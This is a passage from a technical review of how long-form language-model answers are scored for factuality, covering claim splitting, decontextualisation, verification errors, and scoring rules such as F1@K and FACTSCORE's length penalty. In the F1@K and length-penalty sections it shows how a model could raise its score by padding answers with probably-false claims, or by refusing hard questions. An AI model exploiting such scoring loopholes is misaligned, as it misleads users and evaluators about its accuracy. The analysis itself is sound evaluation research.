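Under the clustering rule, adding a claim to a neo-Davidsonian split can lower its semantic entropy. "Turing's death occurred in Wilmslow" and "Turing's death occurred in 1954" form two clusters, for an entropy of log 2, or about 0.69. If the split also includes "Turing died", which both of them imply, the rule puts all three in one cluster and the entropy drops to zero, the same as for the unsplit sentence. Semantic entropy thus comes close to restoring Wittgenstein's requirement that claims be independent of one another.

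The classifier is also better at recognising one style of splitting than at judging implication in general. Huang trained it on a language model's splits of summaries from 180 Wikipedia pages. Its accuracy was 99.1% on held-out examples from the same source, but only 83.3% and 72.0% on two standard tests of whether one sentence implies another. The best off-the-shelf classifier in the comparison scored about 95% and 94% on those two tests.

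### Invented and omitted claims

Suppose that a model's text has a factual precision of *p*, and that invented claims make up a share *i* of the decomposer's list. If the evidence supports none of the invented claims, the score becomes

*p*(1 − *i*).

When *i* is 10%, a model that should score 60% scores 54%, and one that should score 50% scores 45%. The better model loses more points but still ranks higher, as long as *i* is the same for both.

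The share of PredPatt's claims that failed the check against the original sentence, *i*, was about 17% for GPT-4's biographies and 6% for Alpaca 65B's. When Wanner and colleagues recalculated the scores without those claims, GPT-4 (43.8%) moved back above Alpaca 65B (39.4%) but stayed below ChatGPT (45.1%). Invented claims therefore explain only part of PredPatt's unusual ranking.

With FACTSCORE's own prompt, the same filter raised Vicuna 13B from eighth place to fifth, a bigger change than switching prompts had ever caused. Refusals are probably the main reason. The biography files include refusals such as "I'm sorry, I don't have any information". Min and colleagues had excluded these, but the decomposers in this experiment split them like any other text. Vicuna 13B had answered only 77% of the prompts, and its score rose by 7.6 points. The scores of the five models that had answered every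 prompt changed by less than one point.

Omitted claims are harder to correct for, because they leave nothing on the list to filter. *Peerify* (2026), a benchmark for checking claims in peer reviews, treats them as a lesser problem than badly formed claims, because an omission reduces coverage while a badly formed claim gives verifiers a faulty item to judge. That ranking makes sense for testing verifiers. But when the score is for the original text, omissions change it unless true and false claims are omitted at the same rate.

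If a decomposer keeps every true claim but misses half of the false ones, a text with a precision of 60% scores 75% and one with a precision of 50% scores 67%, so the first still ranks higher. If the decomposer misses half of the false claims only in the second text, perhaps because that text is more ambiguous, the second text ranks higher, at 67% to 60%.

Claimify, a decomposer that Metropolitansky and Larson developed at Microsoft, omits some claims on purpose. A language model first checks whether a sentence contains anything verifiable and removes any unverifiable parts. It then checks whether the sentence is ambiguous. For example, "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B" could mean that both companies benefited in both fields, or that each benefited in one. If the surrounding text makes the meaning clear, the model rewrites the sentence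 to match. Otherwise, Claimify discards the whole sentence, including any parts that were clear. It then splits the remaining sentences into claims.

Metropolitansky and Larson compared Claimify with VeriScore, SAFE and DnD on Microsoft Copilot's answers to a wide range of questions. VeriScore's prompt restricts extraction to verifiable claims. SAFE and DnD have no instructions for sentences without verifiable claims. DnD splits sentences and adds context in a single step. The researchers used GPT-4o to split the answers with all four methods, to check whether each claim followed from the answer, and to measure how many of the verifiable and unverifiable details in each sentence the claims included.

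| Method | Claims | Claims that follow from the answer | Verifiable details included | Unverifiable details left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VeriScore | 7,420 | 99.2% | 56.1% | 96.9% |
| Claimify | 12,406 | 99.0% | 87.6% | 88.8% |
| SAFE | 22,786 | 96.6% | 87.4% | 26.2% |
| DnD | 27,717 | 89.1% | 92.2% | 19.5% |

Almost all of VeriScore's claims follow from the answers, but it misses nearly half of the verifiable details. DnD misses the fewest details, but about 3,000 of its claims don't follow from the answers. Claimify and SAFE cover almost the same share of verifiable details, but SAFE produces nearly twice as many claims. Counting supported claims, as DecompScore does, would rank DnD first and Claimify third, even though Claimify has the best overall balance of what it includes and leaves out.

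These results call for some caution because Claimify's developers also designed the tests and used only one dataset and one language model. They judged by hand whether each of 80 claims followed from the text, and disagreed with GPT-4o's label on 5. They also reviewed its coverage labels for a sample of 80 sentences and accepted 97% of them.

### Overlapping claims and repeated runs

A decomposer whose claims overlap can change a ranking even if it leaves nothing out and invents nothing. For example, one decomposer might split "She was an engineer at Siemens in Berlin" into three separate claims, that she was an engineer, that she worked at Siemens and that she worked in Berlin. Another might produce "She was an engineer", "She was an engineer at Siemens" and "She was an engineer at Siemens in Berlin", where each claim after the first repeats the previous one and adds a detail.

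Suppose that model X gets occupations right 95% of the time and the other two details 50% of the time, while model Y gets occupations right 70% of the time and the other two 65% of the time. If the errors are independent, the scores are as follows.

| | Separate claims | Step-by-step claims |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | (0.95 + 0.50 + 0.50) / 3 = 65% | (0.95 + 0.475 + 0.238) / 3 = 55% |
| Model Y | (0.70 + 0.65 + 0.65) / 3 = 67% | (0.70 + 0.455 + 0.296) / 3 = 48% |

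Y scores slightly higher than X when the claims are separate, but X scores much higher when they build up in steps, because the occupation then affects all three verdicts. Overlap between claims shifts models' scores by similar amounts only if the models make similar kinds of mistakes. In the biography experiment, the FACTSCORE prompt, which often builds claims up in steps, ranked the twelve models in the same order as Wanner and colleagues' prompt, which does so much less. The models' mistakes seem to have been similar enough, or their scores far enough apart, that the difference in overlap didn't change the ranking.

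Decomposers also often produce different claim lists when rerun on the same answer. If this variation is random, averaging reduces it. Suppose that rerunning the decomposer typically moves the score of one biography by 5 points. The average over 500 biographies would then typically move by about 5/√500, or 0.2 points. Chance variation can therefore matter a great deal for a single answer's score but very little in a large comparison. Averaging does not reduce the effect of a decomposer's consistent tendencies, such as dropping ambiguous sentences.

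### Decomposers in 2026

Recent studies provide evidence about the quality of the claim lists and how much the decomposer affects verification, but they haven't repeated the most direct test, which would score the same answers from current systems with several decomposers and compare the rankings. Capable models now seem to rarely invent claims when they split an answer, but decomposers still differ in how much information they put into one claim.

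*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports that two of its authors checked 410 claims from 15 responses. One claim misstated the original, and another 13 were accurate but couldn't be understood without the surrounding text. Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026) examined how Gemini 3 Flash had split 120 short segments in *VetScore*, a system for checking veterinary answers against the passages they cite. They found no outright inventions, but 11 segments had problems, including five in which the meaning had shifted slightly and three in which the splitting was incomplete.

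Even slight changes to a claim's meaning can matter. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) reports that its decomposer failed mainly by turning cautious findings into definite ones and by leaving out the size of an effect. If "may slightly reduce pain" becomes "reduces pain", the verifier checks a stronger claim than the answer made.

Iqbal and colleagues ran the broadest test of current decomposers. They had six language models group medical claims into snippets, then had the same six models verify the results. Averaged over all combinations, changing the decomposer moved F1 for detecting false units by up to 0.019, and changing the verifier moved it by up to 0.113. For comparison, verifying identical text a second time changed F1 by 0.013. The decomposer's effect was clearly small, although an average over many combinations should vary less than a single rerun.

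The gain from using snippets instead of atomic claims was larger with the strongest verifier, GPT-5.4. Its F1 rose by 0.045 with snippets from the weakest decomposer, Llama 3.1 8B, and by 0.099 with snippets that GPT-5.4 had made itself.

These figures measure how well a verifier finds errors, but a factuality score can change even if the verifier's performance doesn't. Given the same instructions, GPT-5.4 put an average of 3.37 atomic claims into each snippet and Llama 3.1 8B put 1.37. Suppose 90% of the atomic claims in an answer are true, errors fall at random, and one error makes a snippet false. The share of true snippets would then be roughly 0.9^1.37, or 87%, with Llama's grouping and 0.9^3.37, or 70%, with GPT-5.4's. Real errors tend to cluster, which would narrow the gap, but even a perfect verifier wouldn't remove it.

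Kartáč and colleagues come closer to measuring the effect on a final score. They reran their whole pipeline using two other models, Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemma 4 31B, for both splitting and checking, and the correlation with veterinary experts' scores changed by 0.04 to 0.05. The experts had judged only the original claims, so the change could reflect worse splitting or a mismatch between the new lists of claims and the ones the experts saw.

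Factuality scores therefore probably still depend on the splitting method, though for capable models the differences now come more from conventions about claim size and selection than from outright mistakes. The splitting method may also matter less than other choices, such as the source used to check claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) kept VeriScore as the decomposer but checked biography claims against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search results. Precision fell by about 20 points for the systems that wrote long answers, and their ranking changed. By comparison, scores in the 2024 biography experiment differed by 2.3 points on average between prompts.

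## What is lost when claims are checked separately

Verifiers usually see one claim at a time, without the answer that contained it. This makes each check simpler, but it can remove context that a claim needs to make sense. It can also hide mistakes in how an answer connects its claims.

### Putting the context back

Gunjal and Durrett (2024) argue in *Molecular Facts* that a claim can be too atomic to check. In their example, an answer about a Swedish footballer called Ann Jansson includes the sentence "She was a medallist at the European Athletics Championships in 1986," which doesn't identify anyone on its own. Replacing "she" with "Ann Jansson" may not be enough, because an article about a different Ann Jansson could seem to confirm a claim that is false of the footballer. A claim can also lose a condition or place it depends on. For example, "All taxes must be paid by April 15" can't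 be judged without "in the US."

The usual fix is still decontextualisation, which means rewriting a claim so that a reader can understand and check it without the surrounding text. For example, *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) splits answers about video and audio into claims, then replaces pronouns with names.

But a rewrite can add too much. If it also gives Jansson's date of birth and one of her clubs, an article that leaves out either detail can't fully support it. Gunjal and Durrett therefore call a rewritten claim a molecular fact if it meets two conditions. It must mean the same by itself as the original did in the answer (decontextuality), and of all the rewrites that do, it must be the one that the most documents would fully support (minimality).

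To produce such claims, the method first prompts GPT-4 Turbo to identify whether the name in the claim is shared by several people or things and, if so, what distinguishes them, such as a profession or a birth year. A second prompt adds that detail to the claim. The method assumes that only one name in the claim is ambiguous, and it depends on the model having information about the namesakes.

Their first experiment measured the harm from adding too much detail to a claim. They took 812 claims from fact-checked ChatGPT answers and rewrote the atomic facts in them with two existing kinds of prompt, a simple one and the more restrictive one from SAFE. One rewrite turned "The album was released in 2018" into a claim about "the 'Blackpink in Your Area' compilation album". They then had a language model write an article that supported everything in the answer except the added detail, in this case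 that the album was a compilation. If the verdict on the release date changed from supported to unsupported, the rewrite had caused a true claim to fail.

This happened to 13.4% of claims with the simple prompt and 3.9% with SAFE's. Some of the additions were necessary, and after removing those by hand, Gunjal and Durrett put the harmful share at 9.6% and 1.7%. For biographies of 30 claims, that would be about three claims per biography with the simple prompt and about one in every two biographies with SAFE's. The articles were written to expose the problem, so these figures measure how many claims are vulnerable, not how many would fail with ordinary evidence.

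The second experiment used 726 claims from biographies of people who share a name with someone else. A verdict counted as correct only if it matched the human label and, for a true claim, was based on an article about the right person.

| Claims | Average length in words | Correct verdicts | Correct on true claims | Correct on false claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not rewritten | 7.6 | 68.7% | 77.5% | 22.4% |
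| Simple prompt | 15.6 | 76.2% | 84.3% | 33.6% |
| SAFE prompt | 9.9 | 73.4% | 81.3% | 31.9% |
| Molecular facts | 15.0 | 74.7% | 81.5% | 38.8% |

Every kind of rewriting helped, but the verifier still accepted most of the false claims. The simple prompt did best overall. The case for molecular facts therefore depends on a manual check of 25 claims, in which 52% of the molecular rewrites were both clear and minimal, compared with 24% for SAFE's prompt and 16% for the simple one. The five-point advantage on false claims is also small, amounting to about six claims, since the percentages imply that only about 116 of the 726 claims were false.

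### Rewriting before or after splitting

A pipeline can split an answer into claims and then add context to each claim, or add context to each sentence and then split. Splitting first produces overlapping claims, because the added context repeats details from neighbouring claims. Adding context first produces extra claims, because the context is itself split into claims. For example, if the added context identifies Quentin Tarantino as an American filmmaker in two sentences, the claim "Quentin Tarantino is an American filmmaker" is listed twice.

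*DNDSCORE* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) compared both orders of splitting and rewriting on the machine-written biographies from the FACTSCORE collection. It used the hand-split examples from the earlier decomposer study for splitting and Gunjal and Durrett's method for rewriting. It also tested DnD, the one-step method from the Claimify comparison, which returns each claim in both a bare and a rewritten form.

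A rewritten claim contains several pieces of information, so it may be unclear which one the verifier should judge. The researchers' solution, which gives the paper its name, is to show the verifier the claim with its context but have it judge only the claim. The table compares this method with ordinary verification.

| How the claims were prepared | Claims per biography | Score without separate context | Score with context shown alongside |
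|---|---|---|---|
| Split only | 43.5 | 33.0% | 41.5% |
| Split, then rewrite | 43.5 | 46.0% | 46.4% |
| Rewrite, then split | 45.5 | 44.6% | 61.5% |
| Both in one step (DnD) | 36.0 | 47.7% | 51.6% |

The order made little difference under ordinary verification, but rewriting in either order raised the score by 12 or 13 points, several times the typical difference between splitting prompts on the same biographies. When context was given alongside the claim, the order mattered a lot, and the highest score in the table is nearly double the lowest. Repeated claims explain only a little of the 61.5%. Filtering out near-duplicates lowered it to 59.2%, though the filter missed some, including several versions of "Dr. Dre was a rapper".

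Most of the changed verdicts went from false to true. For DnD, rewriting the claims changed about 16% of verdicts from false to true and about 3% from true to false. In nearly half of the claims whose verdicts changed to true, the rewrite had removed a pronoun, which suggests that the verifier had often rejected claims about "she" or "he" because they didn't identify the person.

These differences are in scores, and a higher score is not necessarily more accurate. In one of the researchers' own examples of helpful context, the verifier rejected the true claim "Prince Daniel is a member of the Swedish royal family" but accepted it once the rewrite described him as "a sibling of Prince Carl Philip". Daniel is Carl Philip's brother-in-law, so the verifier reached the correct verdict on his membership but also accepted a false detail.

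In another example, the claim "He began his wrestling career", about the Mexican wrestler Fuerza Guerrera, passed on its own but failed when a rewrite added another wrestler's real name as his. It passed again when the claim and its context were shown separately. This is correct for the claim about his career, but the wrong name will affect the final score only if it is listed as a separate claim.

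### True claims about different people

Claims can add up to a false account even when each one is clear and judged correctly. In *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies*, Chiang and Lee (2024) asked a Llama model for a biography of Dick Hanley. The biography gave his birth year as 1936 and his death year as 1970, but the first date belongs to a swimmer and the second to an American football coach of the same name. No such man existed, yet Wikipedia supports every claim in the biography, so its factual precision is 100%.

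Their alternative, D-FActScore, keeps claims about the same person together. An annotator or model groups the claims by the person an uninformed reader would think they describe, then matches each group to the single Wikipedia article that fits it best. The verifier checks the group against only that article, and the score is the share of all claims that pass. If a biography appears to describe one man, but four of its claims fit the swimmer and two fit the coach, the ordinary score is 6 of 6 and the D-FActScore is 4 of 6. A paragraph that clearly introduces two men can still get a full score, because its claims form two groups.

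Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that each belong to several people on Wikipedia, 4.6 on average. For each name, they gave language models five retrieved passages, often about different people, and asked for a biography. Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models.

| | ChatGPT | Llama 2 13B | Tulu 2 13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary factual precision | 98.3 | 94.8 | 91.9 |
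| D-FActScore | 92.1 | 78.4 | 83.2 |
| People a reader would see, per biography | 2.2 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| People the facts came from, per biography | 2.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Llama scored 2.9 points higher than Tulu on ordinary FActScore but 4.8 points lower on D-FActScore. Llama often copied sentences from the passages, so each claim was accurate but the answer merged different people into one. ChatGPT usually told the reader that there were several people.

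The evidence for the change in ranking is weaker than that for the fall in scores. When GPT-3.5 and ChatGPT replaced the human annotators on the same biographies, Tulu was slightly ahead on both measures. The automatic D-FActScores were 4 to 8 points higher than the human ones, so the automatic method failed to detect some of the merging. All three systems date from 2023, and the test deliberately gave them confusing passages. The frequency of merging in this test is therefore weak evidence of how often current systems do it when answering ordinary questions, but any score that checks claims separately against all of Wikipedia still has the same weakness.

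### True events in a false order

D-FActScore doesn't check how claims about one person relate to each other. Chiang and Lee give the example of a sentence saying that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain. Both facts are true, but the causal link between them is false. A decomposer that lists causal links as separate claims, as in the bridge example, could catch this error. But writers often only imply a causal link by describing one event after another.

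*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a test made of texts that mislead by reordering true statements. In one example, Mike is violent towards Amy, she leaves him, and she later goes out with John. If the story instead begins with Amy going out with John, this appears to cause the violence, though the events are the same.

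The test has 1,303 items, each based on a television transcript or a literary text with an accurate summary. GPT-4o mini split each summary into events. The researchers shuffled the events, and the model wrote them up as a smooth story in the new order. The researchers measured the shuffling by the share of event pairs in the wrong order. Five events form ten pairs, so swapping two neighbouring events gives a value of 0.1. The easiest false stories had values of 0.8 to 0.9, and the hardest had values of 0.05 to 0.15. People who checked 200 of the stories found that almost all kept the original events intact while changing the overall meaning.

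Zheng and colleagues then measured how often an evaluator scored a true summary higher than a false story (the AUC). Guessing gives 50%. FACTSCORE, using GPT-4o mini, got 50.5%, and three methods that check whole sentences got 52% to 57%. GPT-4o mini reached 64.2% when it read the full source and the full summary. Splitting had therefore removed nearly all the evidence of the false order, but GPT-4o mini still missed much of it when given the full texts.

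Their proposed remedy, DoveScore, separates claims about events from descriptive claims such as "octopuses have three hearts". It checks each claim and then compares the order of the correct events in the two texts:

DoveScore = *α* × *S*<sub>E</sub> × *S*<sub>EO</sub> + (1 − *α*) × *S*<sub>D</sub>.

Here *α* is the share of claims that describe events, *S*<sub>E</sub> and *S*<sub>D</sub> are the shares of event claims and descriptive claims that are correct, and *S*<sub>EO</sub> is the share of event pairs in the right order. If eight of ten claims describe events, all ten are correct, and 90% of the event pairs are in the right order, the score is 0.8 × 1 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.92.

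DoveScore reached an AUC of 65.3%, 15 points better than FACTSCORE but only one point better than the same model reading the whole text. On the hardest stories, it did slightly worse than whole-text reading. Its main advantage is showing which events are out of order. However, it covers only order, so a text with the right chronology and the wrong explanation would still get a perfect score.

### How verification errors accumulate

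These losses might be worth accepting if splitting made individual verdicts much more reliable. Earlier studies disagreed on whether splitting makes fact-checking better or worse. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) examined this disagreement and found a trade-off between the accuracy that splitting adds and the noise it introduces.

Splitting a claim makes it harder for a verifier to overlook part of it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports that when its decomposer left a complex statement whole, the verifier tended to accept it on evidence for only part of it. But splitting also gives the verifier more verdicts to get right. If a text counts as true only when every part is judged true, one mistaken rejection is enough to fail a correct text.

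Suppose a verifier accepts a true part with probability *s* and a false part with probability *f*, and its mistakes are independent. It accepts a correct text of *k* parts with probability *s*ᵏ, and a text with one false part with probability *f* × *s*ᵏ⁻¹. The table uses *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.20. For comparison, suppose a verifier reading the undivided text accepts 90% of correct texts and 30% of false ones.

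| How the text is checked | Correct texts accepted | Texts with one false part accepted | Correct verdicts, if half the texts are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | 90% | 30% | 80% |
| In 2 parts | 90% | 19% | 86% |
| In 4 parts | 81% | 17% | 82% |
| In 8 parts | 66% | 14% | 76% |

Splitting helps here when there are two or four parts and hurts when there are eight, even though the verifier is more accurate on each part than on the whole. Real mistakes often share a cause, such as a missing article, and then they accumulate more slowly. But if most of the texts are correct, splitting starts to hurt with fewer parts.

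Factual precision behaves differently because it averages the verdicts. If a share *p* of the claims is true, the expected score is *p* × *s* + (1 − *p*) × *f*, however many claims there are. With the same verifier, an answer with 90% true claims would score 87.5% on average, and one with 60% would score 65%. The verifier's errors narrow the gap between good and bad answers, but they don't multiply.

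Huang (2026), in *Atomic-SNLI*, tested four small models on a standard task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. As expected, the models were less accurate, by 0.6 to 0.8 percentage points, when they judged the parts of a sentence separately and combined the verdicts by strict rules. But 89% of the 9,824 sentences had only one part. If those sentences came out the same either way, the loss on the remaining 11% was about 6 or 7 points. On sentences with several parts, judging the parts separately made the best of the four models more often right when it accepted a sentence, and it caught more contradictions. Adding up the probabilities for the parts, instead of letting one verdict decide, gave more balanced results.

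### Which claims benefit from splitting

*MiniCheck* found no consistent benefit from splitting, although it used the strict rule and its claims had few enough parts that, by the calculation above, splitting could have improved accuracy. Because splitting also multiplied the running time and cost by two to four, the paper recommends against it until it clearly improves accuracy.

Dey and Collomosse (2026) show in *The Warrant Gap* that the way a claim is split matters a great deal. They compared checking a claim whole with splitting it first, either into atomic claims or into a fixed form with slots for who, what, when, where, why and how. They also tried a second check using the full claim. With the fixed form, a model looks again for a passage that supports or contradicts the whole claim and changes the verdict if it finds one. With atomic claims, it judges each part again with the full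 claim as context.

The table averages the results for three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters. FEVER contains short claims about Wikipedia topics, and SciFact contains scientific claims. A single passage usually settles a claim in either dataset. Claims in the other two datasets, 5PILS and DP, require evidence from several retrieved documents.

| Correct verdicts | FEVER | SciFact | 5PILS | DP |
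|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undivided claim | 86% | 71% | 74% | 62% |
| Fixed form | 65% | 65% | 69% | 53% |
| Fixed form, re-checked | 79% | 70% | 72% | 58% |
| Atomic claims | 90% | 73% | 71% | 61% |
| Atomic claims, re-checked | 90% | 80% | 72% | 61% |

The fixed form reduced accuracy most on short claims, which don't have enough content to fill the slots. In the worst case, accuracy fell by 27.6 points. Re-checking recovered about half of the losses. Atomic splitting was far more accurate than the fixed form and, averaged over all four datasets, about as accurate as not splitting.

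Atomic splitting was slightly worse than undivided checking on both datasets with claims that needed several documents to check. Such claims can run into a version of the Dick Hanley problem, in which one document may support the place and another the date, while the two describe different events. Atomic splitting looks better on FEVER, but most FEVER claims are already close to a single fact, so the gain there probably comes more from how the researchers asked for the verdict than from splitting.

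Splitting did improve the evidence behind the verdicts. Dey and Collomosse used a separate model to test whether the passage cited for each "supported" verdict implied the claim. On average, the passage implied the claim for 44% of these verdicts when claims were left whole and 65% when they were split into atomic ones. Re-checking the atomic claims lowered the figure to 60%, even though it usually made the verdicts more accurate. A user who wants to inspect the evidence may therefore have reason to split claims even when the verdicts don't improve.

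Splitting a complex claim seems to help only when each part has its own evidence. Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, tested this on 399 complex rumours posted on Twitter during five news events. They split the rumours into 1,169 parts, and annotators marked the sentences in news articles that settled each part. Splitting significantly improved the verdicts only when the verifier received each part with its marked sentences. When it received the same full set of articles with every part, splitting didn't help and often made the verdicts worse. The same happened on two other datasets, one of them about COVID-19.

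The favourable result relied on evidence found by people, but an automatic pipeline has to find its own. Wrong verdicts on the parts could also cause errors in the model's final judgement. Leaving a doubtful part undecided did much less harm than a confident wrong verdict, so a verifier in such a pipeline should be able to answer that the evidence is insufficient.

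## Which claims are counted, and how verdicts become one score

If a verifier can answer "insufficient evidence", the scorer has to decide whether undecided claims lower the score. The scorer has to make similar decisions about opinions, repetitions, true statements that don't answer the question, and answers with no claims. The scorer then needs a rule for turning the verdicts on one answer into a score, and another for combining the scores of many answers.

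### What goes into the denominator

Factual precision can rise or fall depending on which claims are counted. Suppose an answer makes ten statements. Six are true and relevant, one is relevant but false, one is an opinion, one is true but irrelevant, and one repeats a true claim.

| Counting rule | Supported | Counted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count everything | 8 | 10 | 80% |
| Count everything, but give no credit for the irrelevant claim | 7 | 10 | 70% |
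| Leave out the opinion | 8 | 9 | 89% |
| Leave out the opinion and the irrelevant claim | 7 | 8 | 88% |
| Leave out the opinion, the irrelevant claim and the repeat | 6 | 7 | 86% |

FACTSCORE's human annotators handled irrelevant facts the way that gives 70% here. SAFE and VeriScore, two methods from 2024 that researchers still use, filter the list of claims instead.

SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), by Wei and colleagues, splits an answer into claims with a lightly edited version of FACTSCORE's prompt and rewrites vague references in each claim. A language model then decides whether each claim is relevant enough to check, and SAFE searches Google for evidence. SAFE excludes claims that the model considers irrelevant from the denominator, but opinions can stay in it.

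*VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) counts only verifiable claims, which it defines as claims that describe a single event or state with whatever details, such as time and place, are necessary to identify it. The model that extracts the claims reads each sentence together with its neighbours, replaces pronouns, and skips advice, fiction and opinions. It found 2.31 verifiable claims per sentence in continuations of non-fiction books and 0.03 per sentence in short stories.

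SAFE's lists included items such as "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number". When three raters compared SAFE's and VeriScore's lists for 120 texts, they preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgements. The test favoured VeriScore, because the raters had to pick the list with the most verifiable and least unverifiable content, and the researchers had left out SAFE's relevance check to save time and money. When they tried that check separately on five texts, it removed 11% of 211 claims, but 58% of the removed claims were relevant. One of these gave the construction dates of an Italian castle, in an answer about beautifully decorated castles. Metropolitansky and Larson's comparison showed that VeriScore also leaves out good claims.

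How inconclusive claims are counted can affect the score more than any of this. VeriScore marks a claim as unsupported whether the search results contradict it or are inconclusive. Human annotators who checked 320 claims against search results found 55% supported, 3% contradicted and 42% inconclusive. Precision is 55% if inconclusive claims count as unsupported and 95% if they are excluded. If only contradicted claims counted as errors, the error rate would be 3%.

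Song and colleagues searched further for evidence on 15 inconclusive claims, but confirmed only one and found weak evidence against another. Some claims are hard to look up, such as "Germany is maintaining its competitive edge in a rapidly changing global landscape". An answer with low VeriScore precision may therefore contain many claims like this rather than many false ones.

Few methods correct for repetition, but *TriQua* counts repeated information once. Its example is a sentence about two trophies that the footballer Ronaldo won with the Brazilian club Corinthians. The decomposer may list the club twice, once with each trophy. If the club were wrong and both trophies right, the score would be 2 of 4 with the repeat and 2 of 3 without it.

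An answer with no claims, such as a refusal, has a precision of 0/0, which is undefined. FACTSCORE leaves refusals out, so a model can decline difficult questions without lowering its score. VeriScore gives zero to any answer with no supported claims, so a refusal scores the same as an answer that gets everything wrong.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) uses precision as a training signal, so every answer needs a score. It divides the number of supported claims by *T* + 1, where *T* is the total number of claims, as if every answer contained one extra false claim. A refusal therefore scores zero. The adjustment lowers the scores of short answers most. An answer with 9 of 10 claims supported scores 9/11, or 82%, while an answer with 3 of 3 supported scores 3/4, or 75%, despite its higher ordinary precision.

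### F1@K

SAFE and VeriScore both report F1@K. If *S* is the number of supported claims and *T* the number of claims counted, the formulas are

*P* = *S* / *T*

*R*<sub>K</sub> = min(1, *S* / *K*)

F1@K = 2 × *P* × *R*<sub>K</sub> / (*P* + *R*<sub>K</sub>).

*P* is factual precision, and *R*<sub>K</sub> is called recall. Recall normally means the share of all relevant facts that an answer includes, but nobody has a complete list of the facts a biography could contain. *K* is therefore a target number of supported claims, and an answer that reaches it gets full marks for recall. F1@K is the harmonic mean of *P* and *R*<sub>K</sub>, which lies closer to the lower of the two.

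If *K* is 10, the long answer with 9 of 10 claims right has a precision and a recall of 0.9, so it scores 0.90. The short answer with 3 of 3 right has perfect precision but a recall of 0.3, so it scores 0.6/1.3, or about 0.46. Other values of *K* give very different results.

| *K* | Long answer (9 of 10) | Short answer (3 of 3) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.46 |
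| 20 | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| 64 | 0.24 | 0.09 |

The short answer scores higher only if *K* is 3 or less. With a target of 64, both answers score very low, even though they contain only one mistake between them.

For an answer with no more than *K* supported claims, the formula simplifies to 2*S* / (*T* + *K*). Adding a claim therefore raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of being right is more than half the current score. The short answer scores 0.46 at *K* = 10, so even a guess with a 25% chance of being right would raise its score on average. A model whose answers fall well below the target can gain by adding claims that are probably false.

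Song and colleagues set *K* separately for each kind of question, at the median number of claims that VeriScore extracts from all the models' answers. *K* was 32 for LongFact, 26 for biographies and 11 for prompts that people had shared from their ChatGPT conversations. A model's score therefore depends on which other models are in the comparison, since adding several wordy ones can raise *K* and lower the scores of models whose answers haven't changed. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs VeriScore with GPT-5, instead uses the median number of supported claims, which will usually be lower.

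In *HalluLens* (2025), a benchmark that includes SAFE, GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 when *K* was 64 and 66.4 when *K* was 178. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision in that comparison, 92.8%, but its F1@64 was only 73.5, which would correspond to roughly 40 supported claims per answer. Amatya and colleagues found in 2026 that changing *K* or the evidence source can shift scores more than factuality training does.

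A high target is easier to defend if the prompt asks for a long answer. SAFE's procedure adds a request for as many details and examples as possible to every question, and *FactAlign* (2024) does the same before scoring with *K* at 100. But Song and colleagues also tried VeriScore on questions that mostly need short answers, and acknowledge that F1@K penalises a model for keeping to the point if other models add extra information. Brevity can lower a model's score even on questions that call for long answers. One version of GPT-3.5 wrote about 16 sentences per answer and averaged 56.0 across six kinds of prompt. A later version wrote about 9 and averaged 43.5, a difference Song and colleagues attribute to length.

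Chen and colleagues avoid a fixed target by adding a multiple of log(1 + *S*) to the smoothed precision. Each additional supported claim then raises the score, but by less than the one before. They still have to decide how much to reward detail, but they do so by choosing the weight of this term instead of *K*.

### FACTSCORE's length penalty

The FACTSCORE formula that Min and colleagues published in 2023 ignores length, but the software they released can multiply each answer's precision by a penalty for having too few claims. For an answer with *T* claims, where *T* is no more than γ, the penalty is

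e<sup>1 − γ/*T*</sup>.

By default, γ is 10, so answers with 10 or more claims keep their full precision. An answer with eight claims keeps 78% of its precision, one with five keeps 37%, and one with three keeps 10%. The short answer with 3 of 3 claims right therefore scores 0.10, far below its F1@10 of 0.46, while the long answer still scores 0.90.

The penalty depends on the number of claims in an answer, whether true or false. If the short answer gained two false claims, its precision would fall to 60%, but its final score would more than double, to 0.22. Adding seven false claims instead would bring it to ten claims and a score of 0.30. By contrast, false claims always lower F1@K, because they increase *T* without increasing *S*. When comparing published FACTSCOREs, it matters whether they include the penalty, since it can change a terse model's score by a factor of ten.

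### Averaging over claims or over answers

A system's overall precision can be the average of its answers' scores, which gives every answer equal weight, or the share of all its claims that are right, which gives long answers more weight.

| | Hard question | Easy question | Average over answers | Average over claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| System X | 18 of 30 (60%) | 10 of 10 (100%) | 80% | 28 of 40 (70%) |
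| System Y | 5 of 10 (50%) | 27 of 30 (90%) | 70% | 32 of 40 (80%) |

X is more accurate on both questions, but Y has the larger share of correct claims because most of its claims are about the easy one. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. Scoring each answer separately and averaging the scores prevents it here, but it gives a three-claim answer as much influence as a thirty-claim one.

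FACTSCORE and VeriScore both average over answers. With F1@K, the score can also depend on whether the averaging is done before or after applying the formula. Suppose *K* is 10 and a system gives one answer with 20 claims, all supported, and one refusal. VeriScore would score the two separately, as 1 and 0, and report the average, 0.5. Averaging the number of supported claims first would give 10, and the formula would then produce a score of 1.

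### From right claims to wholly right answers

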